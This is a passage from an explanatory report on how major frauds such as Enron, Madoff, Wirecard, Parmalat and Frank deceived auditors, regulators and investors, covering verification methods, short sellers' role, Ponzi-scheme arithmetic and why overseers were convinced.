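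Javice appealed in November 2025 (MLex, *Frank founder Javice appeals US fraud conviction, prison sentence*, 2025). She had also asked for a new trial because two of Hellerstein's clerks had accepted jobs at a law firm that worked for JPMorgan, but he refused in March 2026 (Stempel, *US judge will not toss Charlie Javice conviction for defrauding JPMorgan*, 2026). It is unclear whether she has started her sentence. *You're a Good Person Who Did a Bad Thing* (New York Sun, 2025) reported that the judge had let her stay free on bail during the appeal, but the Miami Herald later described her as serving the sentence and seeking a presidential pardon. Her appeal appeared to be unresolved in October 2026, when her lawyers and Amar's were still demanding that JPMorgan pay about $2.1 million in legal fees (Rutz, *JPMorgan, Ex-Frank Execs Clash Over $2.1M In Legal Fees*, 2026).

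### Checks on form, independent repetition and tests of use

Acxiom's count and a referee's reading of a graph check only whether evidence has the features that genuine evidence would have. The Bre-X laboratories went further and measured real gold, but their results covered only the samples they were given. To find out whether a claim is true, someone can also have an independent party repeat the work with its own materials, or try using the thing for its intended purpose.

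| Kind of check | What it asks | How a deceiver can get past it | How an honest claim can fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on form | Does the evidence look genuine? | Learn which features matter and produce them | The result is real but unusual, or the records are untidy |
| Independent repetition | Does someone else get the same result from fresh material? | Supply the material, or blame failures on a lack of skill | The work is very difficult, or results vary from place to place |
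| Test of use | Does the thing do its job? | Rig a small trial, or get paid before the trial | The thing is real but the user handles it badly |

Checks on form usually take little effort and catch honest mistakes well. JPMorgan would have learned something useful from a customer list with half its phone numbers missing. These checks can also catch a deceiver who has not prepared for them. Using only what the two men had reported, readers compared the noise in Schön's graphs across papers, and analysts ran statistical tests on Madoff's returns. But Schön could have passed the noise test by adding fresh random numbers to every curve.

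Independent repetition is a good check when true claims rarely fail it. In the earlier calculation, a true result failed 80% of the time, so each failure was only weak evidence of fraud. Twin holes are a stronger test. Single samples of patchy gold can vary a lot, but a whole hole drilled 1.5 metres from a rich one should find gold too. If a true deposit would fail that test only 5% of the time, one failure would raise a 5% suspicion of fraud to about 50%, and four independent failures would make fraud almost certain. Schön's critics would have learned more by asking him to make a device in front of them, or to lend them one that worked, because nobody could then have blamed a failure on the other laboratory's equipment.

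Whoever repeats the work also has to control the material being tested. A second laboratory that tests powder from a bag salted with gold repeats only the measurement. A blind split sample, which would have exposed Theranos's inaccurate results, meets this condition because the overseer supplies the blood.

Using a product can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. JPMorgan's marketing staff were trying to sell bank accounts when failed emails alerted them to the problem with Frank. The usual weakness of this check is that buyers tend to start using a product after they have paid for it. Repeating the original test makes more sense when use is expensive. Freeport could drill a few holes for a tiny fraction of the cost of a mine.

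Trying out a small part of the customer list would have cost JPMorgan less than almost any other check. Acxiom could have sent messages to 200 customers chosen at random from the list and, to protect their privacy, told the bank only how many arrived. At the usual delivery rate of 98%, about 196 would have arrived, and an honest list would almost never have produced fewer than 185. At the rate the bank saw a year later, about 56 would have arrived.

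Successful delivery would not have shown that the students were Frank users, however. The purchased lists contained mostly real people, who would have received the messages if the email addresses had been better, though few if any had ever used Frank. The bank would also have needed to ask them to log in to their accounts.

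## Short sellers as paid critics of company claims

When a company's shares trade on an exchange, a sceptic can profit from being right by selling them short. Short sellers bet against both Enron and Wirecard while the companies' auditors were still approving the accounts. Frank's shares were not publicly traded, so nobody outside the company could have made money by showing that its customers did not exist.

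### How a short sale works

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. Suppose she borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $50 each, for $50,000. If the price falls to $20, she buys 1,000 shares for $20,000, returns them and keeps $30,000, minus the lender's fee. At 5% a year on the original $50,000, the fee for a year would be $2,500. If N is the number of shares, P₀ the price when she sells and P₁ the price when she buys back, her profit is

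N × (P₀ − P₁) − fee.

The price cannot fall below zero, so she can make at most $50,000. But it can rise without limit, and so can her loss. If the price reaches $150, she has to spend $150,000 to return shares she sold for $50,000.

A short seller also has more at risk as her losses grow, while an ordinary investor has less. If the target's share price doubles, the short seller has twice as much at risk, and her broker demands more collateral just when she has less money to supply it.

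A short seller can be right about a company and still go bankrupt. The Cornell students who studied Enron in 1998 recommended selling its shares at $48. Suppose a trader with $100,000 had followed their advice by shorting 3,000 shares. After Enron split each share into two in August 1999, he would have owed 6,000 shares, sold in effect at $24 each. Every $1 rise in the price would then have cost him $6,000, so he would have lost everything when the price reached about $41. In practice his broker would have closed the position before then, to avoid being left with the loss. Enron was trading above $80 at the end of 2000. If he had been able to hold on until the shares fell to 61 cents in November 2001, he would have made about $140,000.

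### How a short seller differs from an auditor

A short seller has a better reason than an auditor to look for fraud, but much less access to the evidence. Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned fees from the company and risked losing them if it objected to the accounts. A short seller gets nothing from the company she criticises. She earns more the larger the error she finds, and loses her own or her clients' money if she is wrong. But an auditor can ask for invoices and write to the bank, while a short seller mostly has to work from published accounts and whatever former employees and customers will tell her.

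A short position is also weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem. Suppose a company's shares would fall 80% in a year if it turned out to be a fraud and rise 20% if it didn't, and that borrowing them costs 5%. The short seller would gain 75% or lose 25%, so she can expect to profit from betting against a company that is probably honest, as long as the chance of fraud is above one in four. Many short sellers also have reasons unrelated to fraud, such as thinking an honest company is overpriced or wanting to offset the risk of another investment.

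### How Chanos read Enron's accounts

Jim Chanos, who ran the investment firm Kynikos Associates, explained his bet against Enron to Congress in February 2002. He started with Enron's 1999 annual report, where he noticed that the company earned only about 7% a year, before taxes, on the capital it employed. He thought of Enron as something like an energy-trading hedge fund, and 7% seemed very low for a trading firm that dominated its market.

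The return was especially low given that Enron's accounting should have inflated it. Enron counted money it had not yet earned from long contracts as profit, and keeping debts off its books made the capital it used look smaller. Chanos could not have known how much debt was missing, but the return was poor even on the figures Enron published.

He also compared the return with Enron's cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders require for their money. If they require 9%, for example, a company that earns 7% falls short by $2 a year on every $100 invested, even though its accounts show a profit.

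Chanos had two other reasons for suspicion. Enron's senior executives were selling their own shares, which American law requires them to report. This is weak evidence on its own, because executives sell shares for many innocent reasons, such as buying a house. The notes on related-party transactions, which covered Fastow's partnerships, were a stronger sign. Chanos could not work out from them how the partnerships affected Enron's profits. An auditor can ask for the contract behind a confusing transaction. Chanos could not, but a short seller can treat an incomprehensible explanation as a reason to bet against the company.

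This evidence did not reveal the secret promises to LJM or the missing outside investor in Chewco. Chanos had found a business much less profitable than its share price implied, and he could make money from that without proving fraud. By contrast, the SEC had not meaningfully reviewed Enron's disclosures from 1997 to 2001, according to the committee chairman's opening statement in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (2002).

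Another congressman at the hearing mentioned that Barron's, a financial magazine, had put Chanos on its cover as "The Guy Who Called Enron". Magazines rarely feature short sellers who turned out to be wrong, so his success is weak evidence of how often this method works.

### Do short sellers find fraud more generally?

In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) studied companies that had misstated their accounts. They calculated each company's abnormal short interest, which is the percentage of its shares that investors have sold short minus the percentage expected for a similar company. If investors have shorted 3% of a company's shares and the expected level is 2%, its abnormal short interest is one percentage point. The average short interest across all companies was 1.65%.

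Karpoff and Lou found that abnormal short interest rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose more when the misconduct was serious. Karpoff's slides on the research, *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2011), give a median of 26 months from the start of a violation to its exposure. Together, these figures suggest that short sellers typically became suspicious within the first year, though this is a rough estimate because it combines an average pattern with a median. Karpoff and Lou also found that misconduct was exposed sooner when there was more short selling, and that short selling reduced how much the false accounts inflated the share price.

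This is good evidence that short sellers as a group notice something. It is less clear whether they cause the faster exposure, because they may prefer frauds that are easy to uncover. Karpoff and Lou also started with companies that had misreported and looked back at their short interest. An investor who sees high short interest today needs to know what share of heavily shorted companies are misreporting, which is a different number and probably a small one.

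Many short sellers cannot afford to wait 19 months, so some publish their evidence as soon as they have shorted the stock. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 such campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011. Most of the short sellers were too small to move the price by themselves, and they published to persuade shareholders to sell. Shareholders did sell, and trading volume and volatility rose.

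Views of the companies' SEC filings also jumped after the reports came out, which suggests that some investors checked the claims themselves. A short seller's report can give investors a reason to read long filings like Enron's and show them which page to read. But the fall in prices shows only that investors found the reports convincing, and a false report could also convince them.

A company's reaction to its critics may also be informative. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* examined 266 companies that had threatened short sellers, taken action against them or accused them of lying or breaking the law. Over the next year, the companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, or roughly 22% in total. This suggests the critics were often right that the shares were overpriced, though overpricing doesn't necessarily mean a company was dishonest.

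### False reports for profit

A short seller can also profit from publishing a lie if she buys the shares back before anyone discovers it. *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published from 2010 to 2017. On average, the share price fell after the attack and then rebounded sharply. Mitts put the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, which is about $12 million per attack, or 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company. He argued that pseudonyms make such manipulation possible because an author whose claims turn out to be baseless can start again under a new name.

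In an earlier draft, Mitts compared attacks that pseudonymous authors published on the investment website Seeking Alpha with similar ones published there under real names. He also found unusual options trading around the time of publication but acknowledged that he could not identify the traders.

Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argued in a rebuttal, *Distorting the Shorts* (2022), that Mitts's own data showed investors largely thought the articles were correct. Almost 80% of the authors had said they were not short the shares they wrote about, according to Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor a Short Seller’s Confession and a Columbia Professor*, and Block attributed much of the unusual trading to companies' earnings announcements. Block earns his living from short reports, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the 80% figure is still a serious problem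 for Mitts's explanation unless many of the authors were lying about their positions.

A rebound in the share price does not prove that a short seller's report was false. Wirecard's shares fell sharply after the anonymous Zatarra report in 2016 and then recovered, the pattern that Mitts associates with manipulation. The recovery lasted for years, even though Wirecard's accounts were false.

A clearer case of abuse came in 2018, when Quinton Mathews published an article on Seeking Alpha attacking Farmland Partners, a company that owns farmland. He later admitted the article contained errors. He also said he had worked on it with a hedge fund that paid him more than $100,000 that year, according to Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller*. He had bought put options that would pay off only if the shares fell significantly soon after he published, so he had little financial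 reason to care whether investors would still believe the article a few months later.

### Crowded bets, and companies with no shares to short

Short sellers can also get in each other's way. Suppose they have sold 20 million of a company's shares short, and about 2 million shares trade on a normal day. Buying back all 20 million would equal ten days of normal trading. In a short squeeze, a rising price makes some short sellers run out of money and have to buy, which pushes the price up further and forces others to buy too. In 2021 small investors sharply drove up the share price of the video game retailer GameStop while several funds were betting against it. When many short sellers have already noticed a company's problems, fear of a squeeze may keep others away.

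Crowding also makes short interest harder to interpret. If 30 funds have shorted a company after reading the same report, their bets amount to roughly one independent judgment about the company's accounts.

A larger limitation is that many companies have no shares to short. Theranos was private, so Google Ventures could act on its doubts only by declining to invest. Someone could have bet against Walgreens, but Theranos was too small a part of its business to make that worthwhile. Madoff's clients held stakes in feeder funds, which did not trade on an exchange, so the firms that stayed away from him had no way to profit from telling anyone else. Of the seven frauds, only Enron, Wirecard and Bre-X had shares of their own that critics could have shorted.

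A government can also remove the opportunity, as BaFin did for two months when it banned new bets against Wirecard.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research and often appeared on financial television, made his reputation partly by correctly accusing the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four. Prosecutors said he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by publishing opinions and then quietly closing his positions, according to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*.

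One of their examples was a bet on a rising price. In November 2018 Left announced that Citron was buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, then at about $144, and predicted that they would reach $165 before falling to $120. He had built his positions before the announcement, and less than two hours after it he had sold them at about $150, for a profit of at least $960,000.

Prosecutors did not need to show that Andrew Left's research was wrong to convict him of securities fraud. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that regulators went on to pursue some of his targets for fraud. It calls his case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller that concerned his trading rather than the truth of his research. Left argued that he had given honest opinions and had no duty to hold a position for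 any particular time. He also warned, according to The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026), that forcing commentators to disclose their trades would discourage them from publishing accurate information.

His defence has some merit, because investors may change their minds, and a true report is useful even if its author sells an hour later. But a short seller is more believable than an ordinary commentator partly because she loses money if she is wrong. Readers who thought Left still had money at stake trusted his opinions more than they should have.

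Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, predicted that the verdict against Andrew Left would scare short sellers "into silence", according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*. Some have instead changed their disclosures. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters now warns readers that it intends to begin closing most, "possibly all", of its position once it publishes. The warning is more honest, but it also means that readers can no longer treat the firm's bet as a guarantee of its research.

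The verdict may not stand, because Left asked for a new trial after learning that authorities were investigating trades linked to a prosecution witness. Nobody has publicly accused the witness of wrongdoing. As of November 2026, the court was due to hear the request on 1 December and sentence Left on 8 December, according to Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects*.

### Fewer critics, and a warning about more fraud

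Hindenburg Research, one of the best-known short-selling firms, closed in January 2025. Its founder, Nathan Anderson, said no particular threat had prompted the decision. The firm's reports can still have effects. In August 2024 it published accusations against the server maker Super Micro Computer, and in November 2026 the company acknowledged an SEC subpoena about matters Hindenburg had raised, Law Street Media reported.

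The American public can learn fairly little about who is betting against a company. Exchanges and brokers report total short interest, but a short seller generally does not have to disclose her position publicly, while an investor who acquires more than 5% of a company's shares must. In the EU, a short seller must publish her position when it reaches 0.5% of a company's shares. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that would require large investment managers to report their short positions to it every month, but the agency would publish only combined totals. The SEC postponed the first reports, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court sent the rule back for further work. Even with the rule in force, monthly totals would not have shown Left's readers that he had closed a position within hours.

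Chanos announced in late 2023 that he was closing his main hedge funds. In August 2025 he said that the "golden age" of financial fraud he had described in 2020 might be moving on to the "diamond or platinum level". According to *Forget the golden age of fraud* (Rogelberg, 2025), he reasoned that fraud follows financial booms with a delay, and that companies were already exaggerating their AI technology to attract investors. He gave no count of frauds, and short sellers tend to expect more fraud than other investors do. Rogelberg's example was Nate, a shopping start-up whose founder prosecutors had accused of telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines and Romania were doing it. Nate was a private company, so nobody could have shorted its shares.

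## Payments that fell due: why long-running frauds collapse

Nobody could sell Madoff's fund short, but it collapsed because its customers asked for more money than it had. Other long-running frauds have collapsed in a similar way, when the company could not make a payment, sometimes before anyone had disproved its accounts.

A false balance is easy to enlarge. Madoff's staff could add a gain to a customer's statement by typing it. But when a customer withdraws money to buy a house, the fraudster has to pay in real dollars, which can come only from his remaining cash, a new investor or a lender.

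### A model of a Ponzi scheme

Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, described such a fund with an equation that tracks the money coming in, the money going out and the return that the fund has promised. A simplified version needs four quantities. L is the total that customers see on their statements, r is the promised yearly return, w is the share of their balances that customers withdraw each year, and I is the new money that arrives each year. If the cash earns nothing and the fraudster steals none of it, the balances change at the rate

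dL/dt = (r − w)L + I,

and the cash changes at the rate I − wL. The promised return appears in the first equation but not the second, because it adds to what customers can ask for without adding any money.

Suppose the scheme starts with balances of 1 and cash of 1, where the unit might be a billion dollars. It promises 10% a year, customers withdraw 12% of their balances a year, and 0.05 of new money arrives each year. In the first year customers take out about 0.12, so the cash falls by about 0.07. After t years,

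L = 2.5 − 1.5e^(−0.02t) and cash = 1 − 0.25t + 9(1 − e^(−0.02t)).

The cash runs out after about 11.3 years, when the statements show balances of 1.3. If something frightens customers in year 5 and w jumps to 30%, the cash runs out about 2.6 years later.

New deposits can postpone collapse only if they keep growing. If deposits grow at a steady rate g, balances eventually grow at that rate too, and withdrawals settle at a fraction w / (w + g − r) of the new money, where r is the promised return and w is the rate at which investors withdraw their balances. This fraction is below 1 only if g is greater than r. A scheme that promises 10% therefore needs deposits that grow by more than 10% a year indefinitely, which means over seven times as much new money in year 20 as at the start. Artzrouni showed that even this may not be enough if the first investors put in too much compared with the later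 inflow. He also found that a scheme with slow inflows can survive if the manager adds a large sum of his own, which he called a "philanthropic Ponzi scheme".

Artzrouni tried the model on Charles Ponzi, who in 1920 promised to double investors' money in 90 days. Ponzi took in about $10 million in seven months, including $200,000 on the last day. Artzrouni estimated that if deposits had stayed at $200,000 a day, the fund would have run out of money about nine months later. The data are thin and he described the fit as crude, but a fund that makes a promise like Ponzi's can hardly avoid running out of money.

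### What postpones the day

Many investment funds have a lock-up, a period in which investors cannot withdraw. *Investing in crypto* (2021), a paper on speculative bubbles, restates Artzrouni's model with a lock-up. The table, which varies the example above, shows that a lock-up helps a fraudster less consistently than one might expect.

| Withdrawals each year | Cash runs out after | Balances on statements then |
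|---|---|---|
| 12% of balances | 11.3 years | 1.3 |
| 12%, then 30% from year 5 | 7.6 years | 0.8 |
| None for three years, then 12% | 11.1 years | 1.7 |
| 5% of balances | 17.2 years | 3.7 |

In the third row, nobody withdraws anything for three years, yet the money runs out slightly sooner than in the first. The fraudster keeps more cash at the start, but the balances grow by 10% a year, so the later 12% withdrawals are larger. A lock-up helps him far more against a sudden run. If he could have refused to pay out more than 12% in year 5, the money would have lasted the full 11.3 years.

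Customers who withdraw their money slowly help a Ponzi operator most. American charitable foundations, several of which had money with Madoff, generally have to spend only about 5% of their assets each year. Customers like these keep a scheme going for longer, but they also make the shortfall much larger when it fails.

A company that borrows can pay off an old loan with a new one. This may work for years, but each new lender is likely to ask for documents, so the company has to produce convincing evidence each time. Rising markets make this easier because investors who are making money elsewhere have less need to withdraw, and lenders compete to lend. When markets fall, many customers want cash at once and new money is scarce.

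A fraudster may also invest some of the money and earn enough to pay everyone. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (2026) models schemes with some real investments and finds that they may end in profit or collapse, depending on factors such as starting capital, market exposure and how long investors' money is locked up. If any real frauds have ended in profit, investors probably never learned of the fraud.

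### Madoff's last weeks

As share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2008, many of Madoff's customers wanted cash. According to the criminal complaint against him, he told an employee in early December that clients had asked for about $7 billion and that he was struggling to find it. The requests came to only about 11% of the $65 billion on their statements.

On 10 December Madoff told his sons, Mark and Andrew, that the business was "one big lie". He said he had between $200 million and $300 million left, less than half a cent for each dollar on clients' statements. He planned to give the money to selected employees, relatives and friends before turning himself in. His sons reported him through a lawyer, and the FBI arrested him the next morning.

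Most of the $65 billion was invented profit. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee recovering customers' money, wrote in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* that they were defrauded of about $20 billion. By the end of January 2026 he had recovered or agreed settlements for about $15.37 billion, according to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which protects customers of failed brokers and pays the trustee's costs. His law firm, BakerHostetler, reports that about $15.38 billion has reached customers, including SIPC's advances, which is roughly three-quarters of the $20 billion. In August 2026 the Madoff Recovery Initiative (2026) was still holding back about $566 million for three claims in litigation.

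BakerHostetler says this recovery is larger than that of any earlier Ponzi scheme, both in dollars and as a share of the money stolen. This was possible partly because a Ponzi scheme passes most of its money to other customers, whom a trustee can identify and sue. The largest sum, $7.2 billion, came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, who had withdrawn far more than he put in. Some of that money went to the US government, which ran a separate Madoff Victim Fund, mostly for people who had invested through feeder funds. Sherwood News reported that the fund's tenth and last payment brought its total to over $4.3 billion for 40,930 victims, about 94% of their losses. The two totals cannot simply be added together, because the trustee also pays feeder funds.

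Customers as a group have not recovered everything they paid in. They waited years for the money they did get back, without the return an honest fund might have earned.

### Parmalat's missing €150 million

Parmalat, the Italian food company whose auditor received a forged bank letter, had borrowed heavily by selling bonds. Madoff had to guess when his customers would want their money, but Parmalat's bonds had fixed repayment dates.

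Parmalat's accounts showed about €3.95 billion in a Bank of America account that belonged to Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. In March 2003, Bonlat's auditor, the Italian arm of Grant Thornton, received a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance. Someone at Parmalat had forged the letter. The auditor had addressed its request to the bank but reportedly sent it through Parmalat's own post, which let the people it was auditing write the reply.

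On 8 December a €150 million bond fell due, and Parmalat could not pay. It found the money a few days later, with help, but by then its lenders and advisers were asking why a company that reported almost €4 billion in the bank had struggled to pay €150 million. On 19 December the public learned that the Bank of America account said to hold the money did not exist. Parmalat sought protection from its creditors within days, and accountants later put its debts at about €14 billion, roughly eight times what it had reported. Italian courts convicted its founder, Calisto Tanzi.

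The missed payment made people check the account, and the bank's answer showed that it was false. The missed payment alone was not proof, since an honest company may be unable to move cash out of a foreign subsidiary quickly. The auditor had accepted the forged letter for about nine months.

### First Brands: what is admitted and what is charged

First Brands, an American supplier of car parts, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025. It reported about $5 billion in yearly sales but had $12 million in cash and over $9 billion in liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

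Prosecutors have charged First Brands' founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud and money laundering. They allege that the company sold fake and inflated invoices, pledged the same collateral to two or three lenders, and hid debts in companies that Patrick James owned. Both brothers have pleaded not guilty, and their trial was expected in 2027, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Judge balks at First Brands Chapter 11 reorganization approval* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that in an earlier civil case, Patrick James's lawyers argued that no documented tracing supported the claim that he had taken company money.

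Two other executives have admitted fraud. Peter Andrew Brumbergs told a judge that he had falsified financial statements, inflated invoices and pledged collateral twice, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026) reported that Stephen Graham, the former chief financial officer, also pleaded guilty and agreed to testify against the brothers. These pleas are good evidence that a fraud took place, but no court has yet decided whether the James brothers directed it, and both witnesses may hope for lighter sentences.

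The alleged method has the same arithmetic as a Ponzi scheme. A finance company might pay $970,000 today for an invoice on which a customer will pay $1 million in two months. A seller who sells that invoice to three finance companies receives $2.91 million. The customer's $1 million pays one of them, and the seller has to find $2 million for the others. If it raises the money with more false invoices, they must have a face value of about $2.06 million, and it has to raise a larger amount every two months. After a year the debt is about $2.4 million. The finance companies' charges have the same effect as the promised return r, so the false debt grows by about 20% a year without any new purchases.

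Prosecutors say First Brands tried to refinance or sell itself in 2025 and failed because it could not supply the financial information that prospective lenders and buyers wanted. National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* blames collateral that nobody independently verified. Several financing programmes relied on the same reports prepared by the borrower. A direct check would have been to ask the customers named on the invoices whether they owed the money.

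Lenders then put in another $1.1 billion to keep the company running during its bankruptcy, and most of it was gone by January (Knauth, 2026, *Judge rejects First Brands' plan to pay down debts by pursuing lawsuits*). In August 2026 Judge Christopher Lopez rejected a plan that depended on winning about $1.9 billion in lawsuits before it could fully repay even the costs of the bankruptcy, which are paid first. He moved the case to an ordinary liquidation on 1 September. The rescue loan ranked ahead of the company's other debts, but traders had been quoting it at about 16 cents on the dollar, according to Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026).

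### Deceptions that owe nobody a payment

Theranos raised money by selling shares, which a company doesn't have to buy back on a fixed date, so it could have kept running inaccurate machines for as long as investors were willing to fund it. It owed its patients correct results rather than money, and a patient who receives a wrong potassium reading usually has no way to notice.

Schön's papers created no debt, because the physicists who spent time and grant money trying to repeat his work could not demand repayment from him. Javice sold Frank outright, so the bank paid her before it tried to use the customer list. Bre-X needed no cash to support its claim of 71 million ounces until someone tried to mine the gold. Such false claims can last until someone repeats the work or relies on the result, and they may last indefinitely if nobody has a reason to do either.

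Enron was somewhere in between. Its hedges with the Raptors paid out only Enron's own shares, but its loans were real, and in its last weeks a credit downgrade made billions of dollars due immediately.

### Whether a collapse counts as oversight

A fraudster cannot meet a demand for cash with a document, as he could with the checks that these frauds passed, but he can meet it with another victim's money. Madoff paid withdrawals on time for decades, and each payment probably reassured the customer who received it. An honest fund would also have paid, so until the money had nearly run out, the payments were almost no evidence of whether his fund was honest. Missed payments can also mislead. Some honest firms ran out of cash in 2008 because they could not sell sound assets quickly enough.

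Waiting for a collapse is also expensive. In the example with steady 12% withdrawals, an inspector who asked the bank for the balance would have found about 90 cents for each dollar on the statements after one year, 53 cents after five years, and only 10 cents after ten. A collapse exposes the same gap when there is nothing left to return. It limits how long some frauds can last, but it is a poor substitute for oversight, which has to catch a false claim while somebody can still avoid the loss.

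Overseers can look for a shortage of cash before a fraud collapses. Parmalat and Wirecard both kept borrowing while reporting billions in the bank. An honest company may also do this, for example because it would owe tax on money it brought home from abroad. But it should be able to explain why, and to move some of the money into an account that the overseer chooses.

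## Why the overseers were convinced, and who exposed the frauds

Running out of money was only one of several ways in which the seven frauds ended. The table below compares the cases.

| Fraud | Time before exposure | Who accepted it | What they relied on | Who controlled that evidence | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | about 4 years (1997–2001) | Board, Andersen, rating agencies | Brief deal summaries, Enron's own valuations, each other's approval | Enron's managers | Sceptical readers and reporters, then a share price too low to support the hedges |
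| Madoff | at least 16 years (1992–2008) | SEC, feeder funds | Client statements and his explanations | Madoff | Withdrawals that he could not pay |
| Theranos | about 2 years of public testing (2013–2015) | Investors, Walgreens | Staged demonstrations, reports with borrowed logos | Holmes and Balwani | Employees, a reporter and government inspectors |
| Wirecard | at least 5 years (2015–2020) | EY, BaFin | A trustee's letters, later forged bank letters | Wirecard and the trustee | A company lawyer, reporters, KPMG, then the banks |
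| Bre-X | up to 4 years (1993–1997) | Consultants, investors | Correct measurements of salted rock | Whoever handled the samples | New drill holes beside the old ones |
| Schön | up to 4 years (1998–2002) | Referees, co-authors, managers | Graphs | Schön | Physicists who noticed identical noise |
| Frank | about 1 year (2021–2022) | JPMorgan | A count of 4,265,085 records | Javice | Marketing emails that did not arrive |

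The durations are rough because in most of these cases nobody has established when the deception began. Madoff's runs from the SEC's first inquiry and Wirecard's from the first *Financial Times* articles, so both may be too short. Only JPMorgan and EY uncovered a fraud they had themselves accepted. JPMorgan did so by accident, and EY did so after KPMG had refused to treat the same money as confirmed.

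### Six explanations and the cases they do not fit

In every case, the overseers relied on evidence that the deceiver controlled or had tampered with. This only partly explains how the false claims got through, because auditors of honest companies also work mostly from the companies' own records. It also doesn't explain why the overseers sometimes received better evidence and did not act on it, as with the NASD's reply about Madoff's options and the managers' presentation of the first Raptor to Enron's board.

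The explanation that overseers relied on other people's approval fits Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and Schön. It also fits Madoff's clients, who were reassured by the SEC, but not the SEC itself, which had little to rely on besides Madoff's standing in the industry. It doesn't fit JPMorgan either, which arranged its own check on Frank after Capital One had already pulled out.

The clearest examples of a question framed too narrowly are the SEC's examiners, who asked only whether Madoff was front-running, and Acxiom, which only counted records. Similarly, the laboratories that tested Bre-X's samples measured them correctly, but the results could not settle whether Bre-X was a fraud. Enron's finance committee, by contrast, asked the right question, about Fastow's earnings from the partnerships, but nobody insisted on an answer.

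Enron and Wirecard paid the firms that audited them, and an auditor has good reason to worry about losing a client. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that half of the auditors who exposed an alleged fraud at a client soon lost the account, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Only about 16 auditors in the sample had exposed anything, so the 50% figure is uncertain, but the gap is large.

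The SEC, BaFin and the journals' referees did not work for the people they were judging, so payment cannot explain why they were fooled. Payment also doesn't determine what an overseer will do. Wirecard hired KPMG, which still reported that it could not tell whether the partner revenues existed. JPMorgan and the investors in Theranos had their own money at risk, which should have made them careful, but they were fooled too.

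The possible consequences of a wrong accusation probably influenced the agencies that rated Enron, because a downgrade could have bankrupted it. They certainly influenced the supervisor who kept SEC examiners away from Madoff's feeder funds. They matter much less where overseers could have checked without accusing anyone, such as by sending test emails to Frank's customers or keeping half of each Bre-X core.

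Legal threats mattered at Theranos and Wirecard, but they worked on people who already had doubts, so they help explain how long those frauds lasted but not why anyone believed the claims. Enron also pressured its critics. Dyck and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that three Enron executives flew to New York to try to persuade *Fortune*'s editors that their reporter was wrong, but the magazine published her article anyway. Threats do not seem to have mattered at Bre-X, Bell Labs or Frank.

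For some buyers, fear of losing a deal is a better explanation than any of these six. It influenced both Walgreens and the DeVos family's team when they considered deals with Theranos, but it doesn't explain why regulators and referees were convinced, since they had no deal to lose.

### Theories of why experts believe

Most of those explanations concern why overseers stopped looking. In his book *Duped* (2020), Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, tries to explain why people believe others in the first place. According to his truth-default theory, people assume that what others tell them is honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious. That might be a contradiction, an obvious motive to lie or a warning from a third party. Even then, people conclude that someone is lying only once their suspicion passes a threshold.

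Levine thinks this habit is mostly sensible because most statements are honest. If 98 of every 100 statements are true, a person who believes everything is right 98% of the time. People who try to pick out the liars do much worse. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. On the same 100 statements, someone with that record would be right about

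0.98 × 61% + 0.02 × 47% ≈ 61%

of the time, and would wrongly doubt 38 honest statements to catch one lie.

The theory fits the SEC's examiners quite well, because Madoff's contradictions never made them suspicious enough to conclude that he was lying about the trades themselves. The theory fits Andersen badly, because its partners had plenty of doubts about Enron's accounts and signed them anyway. The experiments also mostly concern short statements by strangers, while an auditor judges documents over several months and has a professional duty to be sceptical.

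William Black, a lawyer and criminologist, was a regulator during the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of small banks failed. His book *The Best Way to Rob a Bank Is to Own One* (2005) is about control fraud, in which the person who runs an organisation uses it to defraud others. Such a person can choose the auditor, reward employees who cooperate and dismiss those who object. Black argued that the heads of fraudulent banks sought out respected audit firms as part of the fraud, because a clean opinion from one would reassure everybody else.

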